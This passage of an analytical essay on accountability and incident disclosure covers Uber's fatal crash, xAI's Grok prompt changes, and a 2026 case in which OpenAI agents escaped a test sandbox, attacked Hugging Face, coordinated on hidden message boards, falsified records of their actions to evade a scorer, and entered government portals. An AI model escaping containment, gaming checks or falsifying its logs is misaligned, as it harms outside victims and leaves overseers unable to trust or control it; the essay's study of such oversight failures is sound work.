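The criminal case was narrower, and prosecutors charged only Vasquez. In March 2019, eight months before the Board adopted its report, the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, announced that she had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber as a company. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

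Vasquez had a clear duty and could probably have prevented the death, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But she had no say over the number of operators or whether the car's emergency braking was switched on.

Uber changed its testing after its own reviews and the Board's investigation. It restored Volvo's safety systems and told the Board that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The Board, which could not punish anyone, examined the company's decisions much more fully than the prosecutors did.

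### xAI's explanations for Grok's failures

In 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI explained three failures of its chatbot Grok. The first explanation focused on an employee and the last on a piece of code.

In February, users discovered that Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model, included one to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, posted that an employee had made the change without asking anyone because they thought it would help. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet fully absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk had not been involved.

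In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said in a statement that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt had bypassed its review process, but did not identify who was responsible, even by role. The company promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a team to monitor Grok around the clock.

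In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised in a post from Grok's account and, without mentioning any employee, traced the behaviour to a software update that had been active for 16 hours. The update had brought back old instructions, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct.

The explanations became more specific. Babuschkin's account made the problem look like one newcomer's attitude, but more importantly, it revealed that a single employee could rewrite a public chatbot's instructions without approval. Three months later, someone got past the review process. The July account described the mechanism and quoted the instructions involved, which is much more useful to anyone trying to prevent a similar failure.

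But somebody at xAI wrote the old instructions, and somebody released the update. The company didn't say who had approved either, or what testing it had done. Telling a chatbot not to worry about giving offence is a decision about what kind of product to make, so blaming a code update leaves out the part that executives were most likely to have influenced. All three accounts also came from the company.

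### Who stays hidden when a review names nobody

The NTSB report refers to Vasquez only as the vehicle operator. This did not make her anonymous, because she was the only operator in the car and the press had already named her. The people who decided to use a single operator appear in the findings as "the Uber Advanced Technologies Group", which could mean almost anyone in the unit.

At the invented AI company too, a blameless review that leaves out all names can expose junior staff and conceal their leaders. If it says that "a team lead waived the check under deadline pressure", colleagues can still identify the lead, but the review doesn't mention the executive who set the deadline.

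Blameless reviews don't always shield executives. The Board found no one at fault in its inquiry, but its account of Uber's management was still damning. A review corrects the moral crumple zone when its investigators trace each dangerous condition to the decision that created it, but hides the problem when they attribute the condition only to "the process" or, as OpenAI did in its account of the sycophantic update, to "we".

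Naming individuals does not reliably prevent a company from shielding its leaders, because a company that earns leniency by identifying culprits, as under the Yates memo, may name the people it can most easily spare. Investigators can instead describe the executive's decision in as much detail as the engineer's, including what the executive knew and what alternatives existed. Dekker's warning against moving blame up to managers would still apply, but it is a reason to explain managers' decisions rather than omit them.

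### A record of executive decisions

To do this, investigators need evidence of what executives decided, which is often scarcer than evidence about their staff. In the invented case, the executive may be the only one of the three who left no written record.

A company could require a short written record whenever someone approves a release, waives a safety test, cuts safety staff or fixes a deadline that limits testing. The person with authority would write it before anyone knew the outcome and would include:

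- the decision, the date and the name of the person who made it
- the alternatives they considered
- the evidence and warnings they had received, including any objections
- the risk they accepted, and why
- who could change the decision, and what would justify doing so.

At Uber, an entry for the move to one operator would have shown whether anyone had considered how long a person can stay attentive while watching a car drive itself. An entry for xAI's July update would have shown who approved it and what tests they had seen. The published version of a review could replace names with roles, as long as it included the senior roles.

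Executives might avoid the rule on written records by making decisions over the phone. The company could make this harder by blocking a release until the record is complete and by giving a copy to an independent board member. Some executives would still write bland entries with lawyers in mind, so investigators would have to check the entries against messages and staff accounts.

A court could also order the company to hand over the record, which gives executives a reason to dislike it. But junior staff already face the same risk from logs and waivers. An honest record could also protect executives, because people judging a decision with hindsight could see what the executives knew when they made it.

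The record would also help reduce carelessness. If an executive sets a reckless deadline in an unrecorded conversation, there may be only a 2 percent chance that anyone can prove it, so a penalty of 100 works out to 2 on average. If a written record raises that chance to 50 percent, the average rises to 50 without any increase in the penalty itself. The executive then has more reason to set the deadline carefully and less to gain by staying silent about it afterwards.

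## Whether companies under accusation disclose less

A company that has made a safety mistake faces much the same choice as the engineer in the invented case: it can admit the mistake and accept the consequences, or say little and hope that nobody finds out. But a company also controls the records, and it can involve lawyers before anyone outside knows about the mistake. If accusing a company makes it disclose less, states that sue AI companies may be losing information they need to make those companies safer. Leniency would mostly help companies stay quiet, however, if they say little until somebody accuses them.

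### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. Agents running on those models got out of their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. They also broke into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, as OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had compromised its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its models were responsible and published findings it called preliminary.

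### The investigation that OpenAI invited

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits, to study how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms and findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, starting on the evening of 29 July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August to fill gaps they had pointed out in their drafts, which brought the total to six days. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of access to its models for the analysis.

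OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for anything else. They also couldn't run the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

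OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. If it removed something important and the two sides couldn't agree on how to describe the omission, the investigators could say so at the top of the report. They wrote there that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators made corrections and changed some of the emphasis and tone. METR (2026) had accepted tighter terms a month earlier to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models later involved in the attack. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

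The investigators learned much that was missing from OpenAI's first account, which described models trying to steal the answers to a test. About 1,200 agents used an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they expected an automated scorer to disqualify them for cheating, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained small, successful falsifications.

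The investigators could not rule out that agents had deleted messages or altered other records. They had so much to read in so few days that they left most of it to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators took some time to catch errors these agents made, and could not be sure they would have noticed a lie. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation".

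### What the investigators could not ask

The version on Redwood Research's website lists other questions that were outside the agreed scope, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well OpenAI had investigated the incident.

These limits matter most for the days just before the attack. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to an internal system that supplied them with software packages. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI started a security investigation the next day. It paused some tests, replaced the affected system on 6 July, and approved a restart on 7 July. By 8 July, agents were using the new system to message one another.

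The approval on 7 July was a safety-relevant decision, and it may have been reasonable, since OpenAI had found a weakness and taken steps to fix it. To judge it, we would need to know who made it, what that person knew about the agents' earlier messages, and whether anyone had asked for more time. Wijk and colleagues give the dates but could not pursue these questions, so their report contains almost nothing about the managers' reasons, although it covers the agents' reasons at length.

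Several researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, although this wider pattern was outside the investigation's scope. Their accounts raise the question of what the people who approved the restart had heard about it.

Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their work might discourage AI companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting the report and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions. Still, this is unusually direct evidence that fear of accusation can soften an inquiry, in this case by leading the investigators to adjust what they wrote.

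OpenAI had another reason to limit access. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a researcher on the project, whom OpenAI later dismissed, worried that METR would get too little access. OpenAI would probably have set some of the limits even if nobody had threatened to sue.

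### California's subpoenas and lawsuit

State officials began to press OpenAI while the invited investigation was still under way. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) that 15 states were demanding an account of the attack. The states also told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). On 24 August, two days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, Alabama announced a subpoena in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

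The investigators had seen about 285 transcripts when the states wrote to OpenAI. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI gave the investigators a second, overlapping set of 1,196. This is one piece of evidence against the idea that a company stops sharing as soon as it expects legal trouble, although OpenAI kept its right to edit the result.

California went furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance.

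California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly. *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*, in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô, reports that OpenAI had made only 27 of these incidents public, according to the complaint. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

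Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He says it responded to his subpoenas with "just a smattering" of public information, along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026).

If California's account is accurate, OpenAI gave the state a number and very little explanation, much as the operators in Dekker and Laursen's study confessed their errors without explaining them. But California is suing OpenAI, so its account may be one-sided. Companies also often object to the breadth of a subpoena and hand over documents in stages, so a sparse first response doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to hide anything.

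OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had worked constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so. OpenAI also pointed to its technical report, the independent report, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards.

In *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped. Ignoring a clear warning may have been reckless, while missing it may have been an honest error. California would need messages or testimony from inside the company to show which happened.

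It is just as hard for outsiders to tell who noticed the attack. In July OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Both accounts could be true if staff had seen something odd on OpenAI's own systems without realising where it led. The people on duty could probably clear this up in a short interview. But California also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, so a careful lawyer would now want to review their answers closely.

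The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations, each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size, though a court could count violations differently. California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the challenged practices and change how it tests its models, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). These two demands give OpenAI much stronger reasons than the penalties do to be careful about what it admits.

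No court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law. On 22 November Bonta repeated his accusations in his weekly newsletter, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

### Who disclosed what, and when

Companies had acknowledged that agents misbehave before the Hugging Face attack. The Decoder reported in July that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. It also reported that, according to METR, Anthropic had described agents escaping from test environments to cheat on tasks. After the attack, disclosures came much faster:

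| Date in 2026 | Disclosure | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent broke into its systems | Its own staff detected the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI confirms that its models were responsible | Hugging Face's announcement |
| 30 July | Anthropic announces that its models breached three organisations | OpenAI's admission, nine days earlier |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the invited investigators publish their reports | OpenAI's promise to publish, the letter from 15 states and Alabama's subpoena |
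| Early September | Outside researchers report that agents apparently run by OpenAI had used a German website as a message board since May | The researchers' own inquiries |
| Mid-September | OpenAI discloses six more incidents | The report on the German website and several state investigations |
| 23 September | Australia's prime minister reveals a breach of a government health portal | OpenAI's agents had entered the portal in June |
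| 25 September | OpenAI discloses that its agents accessed US government sites | The Australian announcement, two days earlier |

The order of events does not prove that each one caused the next. Anthropic's announcement, which Anadolu Agency reported at the time, concerned faulty tests going back to April. OpenAI's admission may have prompted Anthropic to search its own logs. It may also have made an announcement less damaging to Anthropic, because reporters were already writing about a competitor with a bigger problem.

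NPR reports that Meta has also found its AI systems had hacked into places they should not have. NPR does not mention a similar admission by Google. If Google has disclosed less than the others, its agents may have broken into fewer places, it may have searched less thoroughly, or it may have found incidents and kept them private. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right by counting announcements, for the same reason that Edmondson couldn't rank hospital wards by their known errors.

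OpenAI's list grew partly because the company was still looking for incidents. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* covered the disclosures in mid-September. At about that time, a Guardian report cited someone familiar with the matter who put the total at around two dozen, according to the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV in *53 de imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT, divulgate de agenții OpenAI*. Staff kept finding new cases as they read old logs, and OpenAI expected the review to take months. Some of the difference between 27 public incidents and more than 80 private ones may therefore be due to when OpenAI found them.

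### The Australian Medicare breach

The Australian health portal case shows another reason a company may say nothing in public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the United Nations that OpenAI's agents had entered a government portal containing medical data. Deschide.md's *Boţii OpenAI au intervenit neautorizat pe site-urile mai multor agenţii guvernamentale* relays a BBC report that the agents had accessed non-public files on the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

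Two days later OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also sought information from US bodies, including the financial markets regulator, the Census Bureau and the Department of Education. It said that all the US government data they reached was public, but that some agents had tried to get around the sites' security measures. OpenAI also admitted that agents had moved at least 53 images from ChatGPT users' activity to places outside the company. Albanese said nobody had told Australia about the American sites.

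OpenAI said it named few of the affected organisations because many had asked it not to. Its policy was to give each one the facts and let it decide whether and when to go public. This is sensible, because a victim may need time to fix a weakness before criminals hear about it. But it also suits OpenAI, because some victims will prefer silence, and the public can't easily tell whether OpenAI is staying silent to protect a victim or itself.

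OpenAI could give a regulator a complete list in confidence, with the victims' names and the date it told each of them, and publish a version without the names. Other companies could then learn how the agents got in, and the regulator could check that OpenAI wasn't using its victims' wishes as an excuse to disclose less.

### Giving outside evaluators a permanent place

An evaluator who already works inside a company doesn't need to be invited in after an accident. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to embed outside evaluators who would report incidents and follow the company's safety practices. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would do the same, NPR reported.

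Anthropic and OpenAI made different first arrangements with METR. Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff what it called "employee-like access", including office space, hardware and internal tools, according to The Wall Street Journal. It told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the design of its models, which it thought likely to leak. OpenAI ran a pilot in which METR and Redwood Research assessed its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

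Anthropic's terms look better for collecting testimony. Its employees have general permission to talk to METR, with a few exceptions, whereas the investigators at OpenAI in July had to request interviews. An engineer who knows that talking to METR is allowed has less reason to worry that an honest answer will count as a leak. But an evaluator who can read everything and publish little may help the company without informing anyone else, so Anthropic's power over what METR publishes matters as much as METR's presence in the office.

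OpenAI later announced wider arrangements, on the day California sued it. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company said four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing. The suit may not have prompted the announcement, because OpenAI had told The Wall Street Journal that it would be announcing such collaborations "imminently".

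No court has yet demanded the notes of an embedded evaluator who witnessed a serious mistake, which would be the hardest test of these arrangements. Employees who have spoken freely to METR for a year might become much more careful after the first subpoena.

### How lawyers change what a company writes down

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, examines this problem in companies that have suffered data breaches. It draws on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, technical investigators, insurers and regulators, and finds that lawyers often run the whole response to a breach, mainly because they can help keep the investigation's findings out of later lawsuits.

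American law protects from disclosure both lawyers' confidential communications with their clients and materials that lawyers have others prepare for a lawsuit. A company that has been hacked therefore often has its law firm hire the technical investigators. If customers sue, the company can argue that the investigators' report is protected as legal work. A court is less likely to accept this if the company would have commissioned much the same report anyway to repair its systems.

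Capital One, an American bank, tried to withhold a report on its 2019 data breach from customers who were suing it, but in 2020 a court ordered the bank to hand the report over. The security firm Mandiant had written the report, and the bank had already shared it with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant, which made it look more like an ordinary business document. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise showing the next report to fewer people.

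According to Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend improvements, because a recommendation can later serve as evidence that the company's security was inadequate. Lawyers also restrict investigators' direct contact with the company's staff and limit which employees may see the conclusions. Some ask for no written report. Engineers may then have to repair a network without reading the best available explanation of how the attackers got in.

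The interviews are good evidence that the prospect of a lawsuit changes what companies record, because the interviewees had different interests and lawyers described some of these practices themselves. But the study can't show how many later breaches resulted. Investigators may also exaggerate the harm, since they want more control over the work.

OpenAI behaved differently in some respects. It let outsiders read a large amount of raw material and publish their conclusions, and it published a long technical report of its own. But the investigators it invited had to leave out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the security compromise extended, which are among the questions a plaintiff would most want answered. A more innocent explanation is that METR specialises in the behaviour of AI systems and OpenAI was already working with the security firm CrowdStrike on the intrusion. Without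 knowing how OpenAI and its lawyers decided the scope, we can't say which consideration mattered more.

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods propose protecting investigators' work whether or not a lawyer commissioned it, much as American law protects the NTSB's accident reports. In return, companies would have to disclose specific evidence and analysis about the attack. Such a rule would give an AI company one less reason to send every question about an incident through its legal department.

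### Laws that require companies to report incidents

Legislators could also make disclosure mandatory. California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced AI models to report certain incidents. The European Union's AI Act contains a similar duty, and a voluntary code of practice explains how companies can meet it.

| Rule | What a company reports | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
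| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Serious safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm |

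California's narrow definition covers a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. It can also cover a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke this and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. NPR reported that OpenAI's incidents did not meet the law's threshold, although its agents' attempts to falsify their records may resemble this kind of deception. The company could therefore lose control of its agents dozens of times without having to tell the state under SB 53.

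The European code is broader, since it calls for a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. But it was written mainly for models on the European market, and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release drove most of the Hugging Face attack, so lawyers could argue about whether the duty applied. Meta has refused to sign the code but is still bound by the AI Act.

These rules do little to stop an authority from using a report against the company that made it. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, but SB 53 does not bar litigants from using them in damages suits, and the state can pass them on to other agencies. In Europe, officials must protect confidential information, but the Commission's AI Office both receives the reports and helps enforce the law, and the Commission can fine companies that break it. American pilots avoid this problem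 by reporting to NASA instead of the FAA.

A 2022 American law offers a closer model. It requires companies to report serious cyberattacks on critical infrastructure to a federal agency. Litigants cannot use the reports as evidence, and regulators generally cannot act against a company using information they got only from its report. The protection does not extend to the events themselves, so a state could still use the company's logs if it obtained them another way.

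Under a similar rule for AI, OpenAI could have reported its count of more than 80 incidents to a safety agency without giving California something to cite in a lawsuit. The state could still have sued over the Hugging Face attack, which was public, but it would have had to find the other incidents itself and might never have found many of them. To adopt the rule, a legislature has to decide that learning about such incidents early matters more than punishing the company for them later.

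### Whether accusation causes silence, or silence causes accusation

OpenAI's defenders could argue that California has taught AI companies to disclose less. OpenAI searched its logs and gave the state a number, which press releases then cited as proof that the company was reckless. Anthropic, Meta and Google may conclude that they should count less carefully or leave the counting to lawyers. Some of the staff who know why managers made particular decisions will also have been told to speak only through lawyers.

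California could reply that OpenAI was quiet long before anyone accused it. Outside researchers believe that OpenAI knew about the activity on the German website, which began in May, and never disclosed it. No state was investigating the company over its agents then. The agents entered the Medicare portal in June, and the public heard about it three months later from a prime minister. OpenAI might have feared future accusations, but leniency after July could not have changed what it did before.

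Most of the public disclosures came after the states had started asking questions, which supports California's position on whether companies disclose incidents at all. The reporting model from earlier can explain this timing without assuming that OpenAI became more honest or more frightened. Suppose a company expects to lose 40 if it admits an incident publicly and 100 if someone else discovers it, and a fix is worth 5. If the chance of discovery is 10 percent, admitting the incident is the better choice only when the loss from admission is below 15, so the company stays silent. After the Hugging Face attack, many researchers and reporters were looking for traces of OpenAI's agents. If that raised the chance of discovery to 80 percent, the threshold rose to 85 and admitting the incident became the better choice.

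Outside scrutiny and legal threats increased together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The timing also doesn't show that accusations produce good explanations. The fullest account of the attack came from an inquiry that OpenAI had invited, while California says its subpoenas produced very little. But that inquiry left out the managers' decisions, and OpenAI chose its scope with the investigators before the 15 states sent their letter. The company may have been reluctant to explain those decisions as much because of trade secrets or embarrassment as because of legal risk.

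A company can also disclose less without hiding anything it knows, by not looking for incidents. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, told NPR that the public relies on developers to look for these incidents thoroughly and report them honestly, and that recent events show they do neither. After the attack, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. If courts punish companies mainly for incidents they knew about, a company gains by reading fewer logs. Companies would therefore need a duty to monitor as well as a duty to report.

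The lesson other companies take from California's suit will depend on which conduct a court penalises. If it penalises OpenAI for the 80 incidents because OpenAI counted them, the safest policy for a competitor is to stop counting. If it penalises false assurances to the public or a refusal to answer questions, silence becomes riskier without adding to the risk of an honest count. Alaska Airlines' policy on error investigations drew the same distinction. California's suit covers both kinds of conduct, so competitors would have to guess which one OpenAI was paying for if a settlement didn't specify.

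## Whether staff can speak safely about their employer's mistakes

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Nobody has publicly accused them of causing the attack. Their dismissal still matters to future investigations, because colleagues who may have to answer an investigator's questions now have to guess what the three did wrong.

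### The leak investigation at OpenAI

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its reasoning less visible. Within weeks OpenAI was looking for the source of the story, according to The Wall Street Journal. Its security team called in several employees, including Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked these three to unlock their personal phones.

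Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Wang was a program manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). All three had contributed to a 2025 paper on why people need to be able to read the reasoning AI models write as they work. Over the summer Balesni had urged OpenAI to agree with its competitors not to build models that hide this reasoning. He had discussed the idea with a board member and a senior executive.

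Balesni said the security team suspected that the leak had come through Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and wanted to see the researchers' chats with him on the messaging app Signal. Korbak and Balesni both had work reasons to talk to Greenblatt. He was one of the invited investigators, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's messaging system as well as on Signal. Balesni said he had OpenAI's permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets from the copy he shared. Greenblatt denies that he gave The Information anything confidential.

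The security officers found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three researchers into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

### What the researchers say

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked company secrets.

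OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. Wang said the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting. She had asked for that access to be removed nearly a year earlier, but the IT department had not acted. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake, and she said she reported this at once and told nobody what the message contained.

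All three deny ever sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and they call the company's reasons pretexts. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. But after the Journal described the phone inspections, he wrote that part of him hoped the explanation was a badly run investigation by paranoid people short of sleep, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

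### What OpenAI says

OpenAI says its investigation found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces the company's statement of 9 October, which refers to a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything the researchers had described. OpenAI also said that it is "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

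OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. Bloomberg reported that some of the information at issue concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*.

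These accounts could both be largely true. OpenAI may have found serious violations and explained them badly to the people it was dismissing. But in its statements it treats the three as a group, so outsiders can't tell who broke which rule, or whether the case against one is much weaker than against another. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself, but did not say what it did object to.

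The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle. Korbak calls them a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, and they do protect secrets if someone steals a phone. But once the messages are gone, OpenAI can't check what the researchers told Greenblatt, and the researchers can't use the messages to clear themselves.

### The letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models, and to support open discussion between its safety researchers and outsiders. They also wanted clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations, so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi).

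OpenAI released a memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. Mowshowitz points out that the company would have said this whether or not it meant it. The company's conduct is better evidence. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to shut out auditors, but its November announcement of four outside evaluators is evidence against this. In its public statement, OpenAI answered the request for clear rules only by saying that many of its researchers already work productively with safety organisations.

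Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked Sam Altman on 29 October to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They also asked him to say by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to outside groups.

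Their letter also repeats a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the report, the executives replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. If the report is right, staff did speak up inside OpenAI, and executives decided to carry on despite the warnings. Casar had written to OpenAI about the attack earlier in the summer, but the company's reply of 31 August did not mention these warnings.

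### Why a justified dismissal can still silence people

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI thought, before October, that there was a 5 percent chance the company punishes people for being frank with outsiders. The engineer has never seen the evidence against the three researchers, so has to judge from the dismissals alone.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 companies punish staff for speaking frankly, and that half of those 50 would dismiss researchers like these without a clear explanation. The other 950 would do so only if they had found a real leak, which we assume is true of 10 percent of them. Unexplained dismissals would then happen at 25 punishing companies and 95 others. After such a dismissal, the engineer should put the chance of working for a punishing company at 25 in 120, or about 21 percent.

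The engineer still thinks OpenAI was probably justified, but now thinks speaking is four times as risky. The engineer would bear that risk alone, while other people would get most of the benefit of an honest answer.

A convincing explanation could have the opposite effect. Suppose every company that found a real leak could prove it, while only 5 percent of the punishing companies could offer such proof. The engineer would then be comparing 2.5 punishing companies with 95 that had found a real leak, and the risk would fall below 3 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why the explanation can matter more to colleagues than the dismissal does.

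An unexplained dismissal also leaves staff unsure which conversations the company forbids. If OpenAI had said that the offence was sending a particular design document to an outsider, staff could avoid doing that and keep talking to METR. Without an explanation, a cautious employee may avoid permitted conversations too.

### Why the company may be unable to explain

OpenAI said it generally keeps individual employment matters private. A US employer that publicly accuses a former employee of misconduct risks a defamation lawsuit, and describing leaked information may spread it further. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI could have good legal, ethical and practical reasons for saying little.

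Those reasons apply mainly to public statements. OpenAI could have told each of the three in writing what they had done, since the letters would have revealed little confidential information that they didn't already know. Balesni invited the company to do this. OpenAI may have worried that the letters would end up in court or on social media.

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers for comments. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had checked the document for sensitive material first. When he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028.

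Aschenbrenner also said that he had earlier been warned for sending board members a memo about OpenAI's weak protection against foreign spies, and that the company told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his departure. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI #8* that the details come from Aschenbrenner alone. He thinks OpenAI looked worse for having told Aschenbrenner exactly what he had done. The company may have concluded that being vague was safer, though nobody outside can confirm this.

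### The review of Altman's removal

If a company can't publish its evidence, it can ask someone independent to examine it and publish a conclusion. OpenAI had already tried this after a much more prominent dismissal. In November 2023 its board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors gave no examples. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

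OpenAI then commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, which examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 the company published a short summary, but not the evidence. WilmerHale found that the removal resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

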